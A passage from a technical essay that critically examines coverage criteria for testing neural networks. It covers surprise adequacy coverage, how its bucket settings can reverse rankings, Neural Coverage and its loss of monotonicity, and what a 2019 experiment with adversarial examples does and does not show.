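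The variance threshold is a less visible setting with a similar effect. Density estimation can fail when a neuron's output hardly varies, so Kim and colleagues drop neurons whose variance is below this threshold. In their 2023 article, they tried several thresholds on the 128 neurons of the MNIST layer. The result for Carlini–Wagner digits was 0.69 with all 128 neurons and 0.34 with the default threshold, which removed eight. Results for the other four methods barely changed. Removing eight almost constant neurons therefore changed whether the Carlini–Wagner digits appeared more or less surprising than normal, even before an upper bound or number of buckets was chosen.

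### How the number of buckets can reverse a ranking

Percentages might still be useful for comparing two suites on one network, with the same layer and the same settings. But the result of that comparison can depend on the number of buckets. In this invented example, *U* = 2 and the scores are

- suite C: 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35
- suite D: 0.05, 0.45, 0.48.

| Number of buckets | Bucket width | Coverage of C | Coverage of D |
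|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 20% | 40% |

With 20 buckets, each of C's scores has its own bucket, while D's scores of 0.45 and 0.48 share one, so C has higher coverage. With five buckets, all of C's scores fall into the first bucket and D's reach the second, so D has higher coverage. With ten buckets, C and D have equal coverage.

C's extra input does not cause the reversal. Without the input that scores 0.15, each suite has three inputs, and C still leads 15% to 10% with 20 buckets and trails 20% to 40% with five.

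A suite gets higher coverage from having many distinct scores when buckets are narrow, and from reaching far along the scale when they are wide. With a single bucket, every suite with at least one input in the range scores 100%. With buckets so narrow that no two inputs share one, coverage is proportional to the number of inputs. With 1,000 buckets, for example, C scores 0.4% and D scores 0.3% simply because C has four inputs and D has three. Some intermediate width is necessary, since continuous scores almost never coincide exactly, but the formula provides no basis for choosing one.

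Changing the upper bound can also reverse the ranking. If the tester keeps 20 buckets and raises *U* from 2 to 8, the width grows from 0.1 to 0.4, and D leads with 10% coverage to the other suite's 5%. The ranking depends only on the width *T* = *U*/*n* as long as every score lies within the range. Such reversals also occur with real images in Yuan and colleagues' counts at different widths.

### Equal steps on an arbitrary scale

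Equal buckets also assume that equal differences in score mean equal differences in surprise. Suppose three inputs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the range from 0 to 1,000 is divided into ten buckets, each 100 wide. The scores 10 and 100 fall into the first bucket and 1,000 into the last, so coverage is 20%. Taking base-10 logarithms changes the scores to 1, 2 and 3 and the upper bound to 3. With ten buckets, each 0.3 wide, the inputs now fall into buckets 4, 7 and 10, so coverage rises to 30%, although the order of the inputs is unchanged.

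The surprise scores already involve choices of this kind. LSA takes the logarithm of a density because that is a common way to turn density into a measure of rarity. MDSA uses a distance, but the squared distance would rank inputs in the same order. Squaring both the scores and the upper bound would move every input in the lowest 100 of 1,000 buckets into the lowest ten.

The evidence for surprise scores doesn't help to choose between such scales, because it concerns only the order of inputs, and surprise coverage also depends on the gaps between scores. Kim and colleagues sorted test images by surprise and found that accuracy fell as they added images with higher scores. Any other scale with the same order would have given the same result. It would also have given the same result on their measure of adversarial example detection, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial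 input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In 2023, Kim and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can define an "accurate" surprise score, as there is no true value to compare it with, and they judged scores by how useful they were for detection.

This limits a time-saving method from the same article. Calculating scores against all the training data is slow, so Kim and colleagues tried using random samples of it. With a tenth of the data, DSA ranked the test inputs of four classifiers in nearly the same order as with all of it. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. That is good enough for many uses of a ranking, but removing training traces can only maintain or increase the distance to the nearest one, which is the numerator of DSA. A tester who samples the training data therefore can't assume that a bound chosen for the full data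 still fits.

### Later practice

The 2023 article kept 1,000 buckets but changed many of the bounds. It added lower bounds, which *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* had already included in its description of surprise coverage in 2020. Kim and colleagues again chose the bounds and the number of buckets by hand:

| Network | Layer | LSA range | DSA range | MDSA range |
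|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | activation_3 | −180 to 2,000 | 0 to 2.0 | 0 to 2,000 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | activation_4 | 0 to 2,500 | 0 to 3.2 | 0 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | activation_6 | −200 to 400 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 2,000 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | activation_43 | −5 to 3,200 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 6,000 |
| Dave-2 | block1_conv2 | 0 to 80 | none | 0 to 150 |
| Chauffeur | convolution2d_11 | −70 to 0 | none | 0 to 130 |

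For Chauffeur, the layer stayed the same, but the new range of LSA scores doesn't overlap with the old range of 0 to 5, and the article doesn't explain the change. Yet the coverage of the original test images was almost the same, 48.9% in the first paper and 47.2% in the second, so a reader who saw only the percentages would miss the change.

For Dave-2, Kim and colleagues kept the same layer and lowered the LSA bound from 150 to 80, which narrowed the buckets from 0.15 to 0.08. Coverage of the original test images rose from 30.0% to 38.8%. The new bound may not explain the whole rise, because *k*-multisection neuron coverage also rose, from 33.5% to 36.2%, though its settings had not changed.

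The three surprise scores can also give very different coverage for the same suite and network. The CIFAR-100 test images covered 62.6% of the buckets for DSA but only 15.9% for LSA and 16.4% for MDSA. Because the range was chosen separately for each score, we can't tell from these figures whether the suite is good by one measure and poor by the others or whether the LSA and MDSA ranges are too wide.

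Yuan and colleagues found it hard to tune *U* and *n* separately, so they replaced them with the bucket width *T*. They reported the number of occupied buckets instead of a percentage. To get the percentage, a reader can pick a bound *U*, count the occupied buckets below it, multiply by *T* and divide by *U*. For example, if *T* = 0.1 and a suite occupies buckets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 25, its score is 5. With *U* = 2, bucket 25 is out of range, so coverage is 4 × 0.1/2, or 20%.

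Unlike a percentage, a count of covered buckets doesn't imply that anyone knows what complete coverage would be. It also removes the arbitrary choice of an upper bound. But without that bound, an irrelevant picture with an enormous score adds a bucket just as a useful one does. The bucket width also still has to be chosen. For CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues tried widths of 1, 10 and 100 for LSA and MDSA, and 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for DSA. For LSA on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they used 100, 500 and 1,000. They concluded that users have to work out the range of distances for each network before applying these criteria, which they considered a serious obstacle to practical use.

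Weiss and Tonella took their upper bound from the test data because they assumed that a practitioner would do the same. They took their number of buckets, 1,000, from the study they were replicating. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also describe surprise coverage as dividing the range of observed scores into buckets. Using the observed range means nobody has to guess a bound for a new network, though the number of buckets is still a convention.

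More recent software has made surprise scores easier to compute but has not settled how to choose the upper bound and the number of buckets. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs LSA, DSA and many other adequacy measures through one interface. The main settings listed in the paper include the layers to use, which the software selects if the user names none, and the variance threshold for LSA, but not an upper bound or a number of buckets. The paper leaves the default values to the software's documentation. It describes the LSA and DSA results as scores derived from the distribution of activation traces, and the results of coverage measures as the proportion of items covered. The toolkit saves the important settings with each score, and anyone who publishes a surprise coverage figure should do the same.

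### Could a rule replace the choice?

The simplest rule is to set *U* to the largest observed score. This adapts the range to the network, and no input scores above it. However, one extreme input can change the result for all the others. In the earlier example, ten noisy copies of a digit have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9, so with *U* = 1.9 and ten buckets, they cover every bucket. If the tester adds a meaningless image with a score of 19, *U* rises to 19 and each bucket becomes 1.9 wide. All ten copies then fall in the first bucket and the new image falls in the last, so coverage drops from 100% to 20%.

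Under this rule, adding an input can lower coverage, which cannot happen with a fixed bound. Two suites with different maximum scores also get different buckets. Taking the largest score across all the suites being compared would give them the same buckets, but adding a new suite could then change the results for the old ones. This matters little for Weiss and Tonella's purpose, because they were ordering inputs within one fixed set of test data, but the effects matter a lot to a team that wants to track coverage as its test suite grows.

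The tester could instead set the upper bound to the largest score in the training data, removing each training input from the reference data before scoring it. This bound would stay fixed during testing, but it might depend on one mislabelled training picture. It would also exclude test inputs more surprising than anything in the training data, which may be the ones the tester wants.

A percentile is less sensitive to single inputs. If *U* is the 99th percentile of the scores of 50,000 training images, 500 images lie above it, and one more unusual image will hardly move it. But the tester has to choose the percentile, which can matter as much as choosing *U* directly. If the 99th percentile is 1 and the 99.9th is 2, choosing the higher one doubles the width of every bucket, which is enough to turn C's lead over D into a tie. A percentile also doesn't solve the problem of scale. In the example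 with scores of 10, 100 and 1,000, coverage changed even though the two bounds already matched.

A more thorough fix is to place the boundaries so that each bucket contains the same share of the training scores, rather than making the buckets equally wide. With ten buckets, the lowest tenth of the training scores defines the first bucket, the next tenth the second, and so on. Taking logarithms of the scores or squaring them would then leave coverage unchanged, because the boundaries move with the scores. The engineer who doubled a layer's outputs would also get the same LSA coverage as before. Percentages would have a common meaning, the share of equally likely levels of surprise that a suite reaches.

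They would also have a baseline. If *m* test inputs are random draws from the same source as the training data, and their scores follow the same distribution, expected coverage is

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵐ

for any network and any layer. In practice, ordinary test inputs may score somewhat higher than training inputs, because training fits the network to the latter. A separate collection of ordinary inputs would therefore be a better basis for the boundaries.

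With 1,000 equal-share buckets and 10,000 inputs, expected baseline coverage is above 99.99%, so an ordinary test set of the usual size would leave almost no room for improvement. Surprising inputs could hardly raise the score, because most of the buckets lie where the training data are plentiful. If 90% of training scores are at or below 0.5, nine of ten buckets lie in that range and the tenth covers everything higher. Seven of the ten noisy copies score above 0.5, so the suite covers at most four buckets. The tester could add buckets above the highest training score, but would then have to choose their width and an upper bound, so the original problem would remain for the most novel inputs.

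Giving each bucket an equal share of the training scores does not prevent reversals between suites either. If the training scores were spread evenly from 0 to 2, the new buckets would be identical to the old ones, and C and D would change places as before. No rule for placing boundaries determines how many buckets there should be. At best, a tester can calculate coverage for several numbers of buckets and trust a ranking only if it stays the same.

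### Retraining the same network 100 times

All these rules assume a fixed trained network, but developers often retrain their networks, and chance differences in training can change the surprise scores. To measure this effect, Weiss and colleagues trained one network design 100 times on MNIST. For each network, they calculated LSA and DSA for the 10,000 ordinary test digits and for two altered versions of them: adversarial examples made for that network, and realistic corruptions such as changes of contrast or added marks.

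They did not calculate surprise coverage. They measured how well the scores separated altered digits from ordinary ones, on the same scale as in the comparison of layers above:

| Altered digits | Score | Mean of 100 networks | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
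| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

Both scores worked on average, but LSA was less stable. Its result for adversarial digits was 0.963 with the best network and 0.882 with the worst, although the networks had the same design and training data. Some of this variation may come from the adversarial examples, since each network had its own. For corrupted digits, which don't depend on the network, the gap between best and worst was less than half as large. The width of the bumps in the density estimate also strongly affected both the level and the stability of the LSA results. Weiss and colleagues advised averaging LSA over several independently trained networks.

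Coverage could vary between the 100 networks more or less than these figures suggest, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining added 89 to every LSA score, detection would not change, but coverage with a fixed bound of 100 could fall sharply. Conversely, ordinary and altered digits could swap scores, which would ruin detection but leave the coverage of the combined suite unchanged. To measure how much coverage varies, researchers would have to score one fixed suite on each of the 100 networks with the same bound and buckets. Until they do, a team that retrains its network and sees coverage rise from 40% to 45% on an unchanged suite can't tell whether the difference is more than chance.

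## Neural Coverage: a suite score without buckets

Yuan and colleagues abandoned buckets rather than look for better settings. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs of a network's neurons vary over a test suite. It has no upper bound and nothing for the tester to tune.

### The case against buckets

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier criteria borrowed too much from ordinary software testing. Counting statements makes sense because a statement either runs or doesn't, but a neuron's output is a continuous number, and sorting it into "covered" and "not covered" discards most of its information. Neurons also aren't independent units, because the neurons in a layer process an input together and their outputs often rise and fall together.

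Yuan and colleagues built three models around the same small network and trained them on handwritten digits. One generated random digits, one generated digits of a requested class, and one classified digits. When they plotted the outputs of two neurons against each other, the points formed very different shapes in the three models. They concluded that ranges and distances, which earlier criteria rely on, can hardly capture such differences.

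They drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion and marked existing criteria against them. Surprise coverage appears in three versions, LSC, DSC and MDSC, which use LSA, DSA and MDSA:

| Requirement | LSC | DSC | MDSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes neurons' continuous outputs precisely | no | no | no |
| Captures correlations between neurons | no | no | no |
| Analyses how a layer's outputs are distributed | partly | partly | partly |
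| Considers how dense the outputs are in different regions | partly | no | no |
| Can use knowledge from the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Runs as matrix calculations, which suit modern hardware | yes | yes | yes |
| Updates cheaply when new inputs arrive | no | no | yes |
| Has no settings to tune | no | no | no |

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet all eight, and it is the only criterion in their comparison that does. Some of the marks are debatable. For example, MDSC is marked as failing on correlations even though the Mahalanobis distance takes them into account. Yuan and colleagues explain that MDSC uses fixed correlations from the training data, while NLC measures how the test inputs change them.

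The complaint about computing time is easier to check. LSC and DSC compare each new input with all the training traces. For 10,000 small photographs on one network, LSC took 37.3 seconds and DSC took 432.5, while MDSC took 14.3 and NLC took 4.4.

Yuan and colleagues' first complaint is about sorting surprise scores into buckets. Kim and colleagues had made the same objection to neuron criteria in the paper that introduced surprise coverage, writing that these criteria are "fundamentally discretisations" and ignore the continuous nature of neuron outputs.

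### How to calculate NLC

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's output over the suite, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It also uses the covariance of each pair of neurons. For neurons *i* and *j* with outputs *oᵢ* and *oⱼ*, the covariance is

cov(*i*, *j*) = average of (*oᵢ* − mean of *oᵢ*) × (*oⱼ* − mean of *oⱼ*).

It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of *d* neurons, these numbers form a table with *d* rows and *d* columns, the covariance matrix. The layer's score is the average size of the entries, ignoring minus signs:

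NLC of a layer = (1/*d*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|.

The network's NLC is the sum of the scores of its layers.

Unlike surprise coverage, NLC compares a suite's inputs with one another, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of diversity. The two cat pictures from the earlier example, with traces (3, 4) and (−3, −4), show the difference. Both had a DSA of 0.5, so they shared a bucket and the second added nothing to surprise coverage. For NLC, the first neuron's outputs, 3 and −3, have a variance of 9, the second neuron's, 4 and −4, have a variance of 16, and the covariance is 12. The layer's score is therefore (9 + 12 + 12 + 16)/4 = 12.25, whereas two copies of the same picture would score 0. Testers can also start the covariance matrix from the training data and measure how much a suite adds.

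NLC has no settings, but it still lacks a common unit. If the engineer in the earlier example doubled a layer's outputs without changing any prediction, every covariance in that layer would be four times as large. Layers with large outputs can therefore dominate the sum. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of NLC for every network and image collection they tried. The tester no longer has to choose a layer, but the score in effect measures mostly the last one. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

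Adding up the entries of the matrix can also raise the score when neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 4. If they vary independently, the layer's score is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. If their outputs always rise and fall by the same amount, the covariance is also 4 and the score doubles to 4, even though every trace lies on one line.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues would replace the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which reflects the volume that the traces spread over. In this example, the determinant is 16 for the independent neurons and 0 for the others. They also give two matrices for three neurons with different patterns of correlation that have the same NLC, 16/9, but determinants of 56 and 48. However, the determinant is always zero unless the suite has more inputs than the layer has neurons, so a layer of 128 neurons needs at least 129 inputs.

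### Adding tests can lower the score

The main objection to NLC, raised in a paper by five researchers, is that it isn't a coverage criterion. Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had created surprise coverage with Robert Feldt, whom the paper thanks for feedback. Kim and Yoo therefore had a stake in the comparison, although anyone can check the paper's arithmetic.

They want a coverage criterion to have three properties. Monotonicity means that coverage never falls when a tester adds tests. Order independence means that coverage does not depend on the order of the tests. Boundedness means that coverage has a known maximum, so testers can set a goal and know when they have reached it. Monotonicity has a long history in ordinary software testing. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give it as an axiom: once a program counts as adequately tested, running more tests cannot make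 it inadequately tested.

Plain NLC lacks this property. Suppose a suite has two inputs, for which one neuron's outputs are +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

(100 + 100)/2 = 100.

The tester adds two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance is now

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so it exposes at least as many mistakes, but its score is lower.

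Adding an input often lowers a neuron's variance. It does so if the neuron's output for that input is within about one standard deviation of the mean. If the outputs follow a bell curve, that is true of roughly two thirds of new inputs from the same source.

Inputs that expose mistakes can also lower the score. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 texts that a language model handled correctly and added 5,000 altered versions that it got wrong. They repeated this with several models, tasks and methods of altering the text. Adding the altered versions lowered plain NLC in all 13 of the comparisons they tabulated. The largest fall was from 0.188 to 0.154.

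### The repair makes order matter

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises and ignore inputs that would lower it. This makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. In the example, if the inputs at +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and it stays there because +5 and −5 are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

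To see how much this matters in practice, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues calculated NLC for the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on three networks. They shuffled the images 20 times and compared the highest score with the lowest:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These are the largest gaps among 20 runs, so a typical difference is smaller. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average or less. The effect is also small compared with the differences between suites that Yuan and colleagues reported, which were often twofold or more. But it would matter to a team checking whether new tests had raised the score by 3%.

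When the researchers left the images in their original order, the score was the same every time. A team could therefore get repeatable results by fixing an order, but the choice of order would be arbitrary, and two suites with different inputs have no common order.

Ren and colleagues also tested the repaired version, whose score cannot fall during a single continuous run. The enlarged suite still scored lower than the original in four of the 13 comparisons. They attribute the erratic results to input order.

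### Why surprise coverage has all three properties

Surprise coverage avoids these problems because filled buckets stay filled, whatever order the inputs come in. For the four outputs above, suppose that an input's surprise score is the absolute value of its output, that *U* = 10 and that there are ten buckets. The inputs at +10 and −10 fill bucket 10, and those at +5 and −5 fill bucket 5, so coverage rises from 10% to 20% whatever their order.

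Yuan and colleagues' count of occupied buckets never falls and does not depend on order, even without an upper bound. The upper bound *U* gives the count a maximum by limiting the number of buckets to *n*.

The settings are therefore arbitrary, but they give surprise coverage properties that NLC lacks, provided that the tester fixes them, along with the network, the layer and the reference data, before comparing suites. If the tester instead sets *U* to the highest score observed so far, a single extreme input can lower coverage, so the measure loses monotonicity, one of the main arguments for having buckets.

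### How much a known maximum is worth

Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave NLC no maximum. They think no level of coverage can show that a network's behaviour has been fully explored, so developers should raise NLC as far as they can. They suggest that little remains to explore once the score stops rising. But the score may also stop rising because the tester keeps drawing inputs from the same source. For example, a network tested on photographs from one sunny town could still fail in snow, even if ten thousand more photographs from that town left NLC unchanged.

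Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that this gives developers no usable stopping point. They accept that full coverage is often impractical even in ordinary software, where developers choose reasonable targets instead. That describes ordinary practice fairly, but it helps less with surprise coverage, because a tester can read an untested branch to decide whether to cover it but has nothing to read for an empty bucket.

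Whether 100% surprise coverage is a useful stopping point depends on *U* and *n*, which can make it trivial or impossible to reach.

Other bounded criteria have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 training images alone give 100% neuron coverage on ResNet with a threshold of 0.2, so a tester who stopped at 100% would not run any new tests. Ren and colleagues found that 5,000 ordinary texts gave 100% neuron coverage on the language model BERT at a threshold of 0.25, so the score could not rise when they added failures.

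Nor do the three formal properties show that a score tracks the quality of a suite. Suppose a tester ignores the network entirely and scores a suite of *m* different inputs as

min(*m*, 1,000)/1,000.

This score never falls when the tester adds inputs, does not depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%. But it only measures the number of inputs, so a thousand pictures of the same cat score 100%. It also equals the highest surprise coverage that *m* inputs can reach with 1,000 buckets. Researchers need experiments to show that surprise coverage is better than this count.

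Ren and colleagues tested *k*-multisection neuron coverage, which has all three properties, but not surprise coverage. They compared 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong with 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still got right. With 100 sections per neuron, the harmless alterations raised coverage by 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the type of model. The failures raised it by only 0.1 to 0.4 points more. Most of the increase therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not they exposed a mistake.

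Monotonicity may not be desirable in a measure of diversity. If a tester adds a thousand near-copies to a varied suite, its inputs become more alike on average, so a diversity score can reasonably fall. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues insist that coverage and diversity are different, and they accept that NLC, despite its formal faults, may be useful for comparing suites or guiding a test generator. The fall from 100 to 62.5 is a serious fault if the score is meant to record what testers have covered so far, but it may be correct if the score is meant to describe how varied the suite is.

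### Could a score be continuous and never fall?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge that replacing NLC's sum with the determinant would not be enough, because inputs near the centre can lower the determinant too. They suggest that a measure based on volume might be continuous and still have the first two properties, but they do not develop the idea. They warn that such a measure could be hard to calculate and might not give an intuitive percentage.

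A simple version for surprise scores would place an interval of fixed length around each score and measure how much of the range the intervals cover together. Overlapping parts count once, so adding an input never lowers the total and order is irrelevant. With *U* = 2 and intervals 0.2 long, three scores from the first worked example give these results:

| Scores in the suite | Coverage with ten buckets | Coverage with intervals |
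|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.40 and 0.41 | 20% | 10.5% |
| 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50 | 20% | 15% |

With intervals, the amount each score adds depends on its distance from the other scores, not on where a bucket boundary falls. The tester must still choose the interval length and upper bound, and two very different pictures with the same surprise score still count as one.

Measuring volume around the activation traces themselves would distinguish those pictures. In the two-neuron example, the tester could draw a circle around each trace and measure the total area covered. The two cat pictures on opposite sides of the training cat would each add a full circle's area if the circles were small enough not to overlap. With 128 neurons, the circles become 128-dimensional balls. Their combined volume is much harder to calculate, and it would probably be a minute fraction of any region large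 enough to contain all the traces, so almost any suite would score close to zero percent.

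## The 2019 experiment that added new inputs to a growing suite

Kim and colleagues' main evidence that surprise coverage reflects input diversity comes from one experiment in their paper that introduced the measure. They added unusual inputs to an ordinary test set in batches, and after each batch recorded surprise coverage and four older criteria. They wanted surprise coverage to agree with the older criteria because otherwise, they wrote, it might be measuring "something other than input diversity".

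### Method and results

Two of the older criteria were neuron coverage and *k*-multisection neuron coverage. The other two, also from Ma and colleagues, are based on extreme neuron outputs. Neuron boundary coverage has two targets per neuron, an output below the lowest value seen in training and an output above the highest. Strong neuron activation coverage has only the upper target.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the suite began with the 10,000 original test images. Kim and colleagues then added five batches of 1,000 adversarial examples. Each batch came from a different published method, known as FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. The table gives coverage in percent after each batch:

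| Network and criterion | Original images | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSC | 29.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| MNIST, DSC | 46.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| MNIST, neuron | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| MNIST, *k*-multisection | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| MNIST, neuron boundary | 6.5 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
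| MNIST, strong activation | 10.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LSC | 46.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DSC | 66.2 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, neuron | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-10, *k*-multisection | 28.8 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, neuron boundary | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, strong activation | 12.6 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 47.7 |

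The two steering networks started with 5,614 road images. For Dave-2, each batch added 700 synthetic images from the DeepXplore tool. The first batch hid part of the scene behind a black rectangle, the second used several rectangles, and the third changed the lighting. LSC rose from 30.0% to 42.0% with the first batch, did not change with the second, and rose to 76.0% with the third. For Chauffeur, each batch added 1,000 images altered at random by shifting, rotating, blurring and similar changes, and LSC rose from 48.9% to 53.5%, then 56.1%, then 58.4%.

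Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage is correlated with the other criteria, except for neuron coverage, which often stayed level. They based this on the table and plots of it, and did not report a correlation coefficient. The figures are difficult to interpret, though they seem sound. The programme of ICSE 2019, the software engineering conference where they presented the paper, lists it with a "Results Reproduced" badge.

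### A score that could not fall

Each suite in the experiment contains the previous one. Surprise coverage and all four neuron criteria can't fall when a suite grows, so any that changed had to rise. LSC, DSC, *k*-multisection coverage and neuron boundary coverage each rose with every batch on MNIST, so the rank correlation between any two of them is exactly 1. Each also has a rank correlation of 1 with the number of images in the suite, so a criterion that only counted images would have agreed with them just as well.

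Neuron coverage sometimes stayed flat as the suite grew, which shows that adding inputs doesn't guarantee a rise in coverage. The experiment can therefore reveal a criterion that fails to respond to new inputs. It can't show whether a rise came from the inputs' variety or their number.

Kim and colleagues describe the growing suites as having "increasing input diversity", but they assumed this rather than measuring it. They made the adversarial examples by changing the original test images too slightly for people to notice. To a person, the final MNIST suite would look like 10,000 digits plus 5,000 near-duplicates. The network may still process the altered digits very differently, since Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that images that look alike to people can produce very different neuron outputs. Whether the suite became more diverse depends on whether the tester cares about differences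 people can see or differences in how the network processes the images.

### How much of the rise could come from size?

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) objected that neither this experiment nor the earlier one by Ma and colleagues controlled for suite size. Ma and colleagues had added adversarial examples to the MNIST test set and found, for instance, that one method raised multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%. They took such increases to suggest that tests with higher coverage might find more defects.

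To check the objection, Chen and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test images in half. The first 5,000 images gave 58.53% *k*-multisection coverage on a ResNet-20 network. Adding 5,000 adversarial Carlini–Wagner examples raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

That result is damaging for *k*-multisection coverage but inconclusive for surprise coverage. The 2019 experiment's figures allow a rough check. The 10,000 MNIST images filled 295 LSC buckets, so at most 295 buckets held a single image. By the Good–Turing estimate described earlier, the chance that another ordinary image fills a new bucket is therefore at most 295/10,000, or 2.95%. Another 1,000 ordinary digits would be expected to fill at most about 30 new buckets, raising coverage by 3.0 percentage points, compared with the 5.4 points added by the first adversarial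 batch.

| Network and measure | Most that ordinary images would be expected to add (points) | Actual rise from first batch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSC | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| MNIST, DSC | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LSC | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, DSC | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Dave-2, LSC | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Chauffeur, LSC | 8.7 | 4.6 |

In four of the six cases, coverage rose too much for the suite's larger size alone to be a likely explanation. Size alone might explain the rise in the other two, but the estimated limit on its effect is probably too high, since many filled buckets likely held more than one image. The estimate also treats the images as independent draws, which is doubtful for pictures from a moving car.

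So the unusual inputs probably raised coverage by more than their number alone would explain. This would be expected if adversarial examples tend to have higher surprise scores, since they could then reach buckets that ordinary images leave empty. But a rise in coverage when unfamiliar inputs are added does not show that coverage measures diversity.

### Agreement with the neuron criteria

The size of each rise is a better test of agreement than its direction, and the criteria often disagree on size. On MNIST, the BIM-B batch produced the largest rises in *k*-multisection coverage and the two criteria for extreme outputs. It also produced the largest rise in LSC, 19.2 points, but DSC rose by only 2.2. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B again produced the largest rises in those three neuron criteria. There it also produced the largest rise in DSC, 10.3 points, while LSC rose by 1.9.

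The choice of layer may explain the LSC result on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues calculated it from the third activation layer, where LSA distinguished BIM-B examples from ordinary images with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.997 on the sixth layer. When they repeated the experiment for their 2023 article, they used the sixth layer and a different range of scores, and the BIM-B batch raised LSC by 39.1 points.

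The Dave-2 results also changed in the repeat. The batch with several rectangles raised LSC by 7.1 points instead of 0, and the lighting batch raised it by 5.6 points instead of 34. The reduced upper bound may be the reason, since relit images that scored above 80 would no longer have counted toward coverage. The article does not say whether many did.

Even close agreement would mean little unless the neuron criteria measure diversity, and Kim and colleagues criticised those criteria in the same paper. They could still use them as a rough check without contradicting themselves, because a sharp disagreement would have been a warning. But when neuron coverage did disagree, they treated it as the exception and kept their conclusion.

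Neuron coverage also depends heavily on its threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that the MNIST test images achieved 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a small network, with a threshold of 0, but 23.8% with 0.75. Kim and colleagues used 0.5, and another threshold might have given a different pattern of rises and plateaus.

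*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether networks with higher coverage withstand tampering better. According to the summary in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), the coverage measures correlated with each other, but networks retrained to have higher coverage were not necessarily more robust.

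Comparing DSC with something other than coverage would be more informative. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) compared it with mutation scores, which reflect how well a test set reveals seeded defects. Using 129 altered networks, they found a correlation of only 0.25. Their own measure, based on the distance of test inputs from the centre of their true class, reached 0.87. They had an interest in their measure doing better, and finding seeded defects is a different goal from diversity, but their test at least allowed for a low correlation.

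### The Carlini–Wagner batch

The last MNIST batch added 1,000 Carlini–Wagner digits, and LSC rose from 61.9% to 62.0%, or one more bucket out of 1,000. The network classified about 9% of all the Carlini–Wagner digits correctly, so it probably misclassified around 900 of the digits in this batch.

One reason is that these digits usually had lower LSA than ordinary test digits on the layer used to compute LSC, which is why the detection score mentioned earlier was 0.38. A low LSA means that the altered digit looked typical of the class the network assigned to it, even when that class was wrong. Ordinary digits had probably already filled most of the low-LSA buckets.

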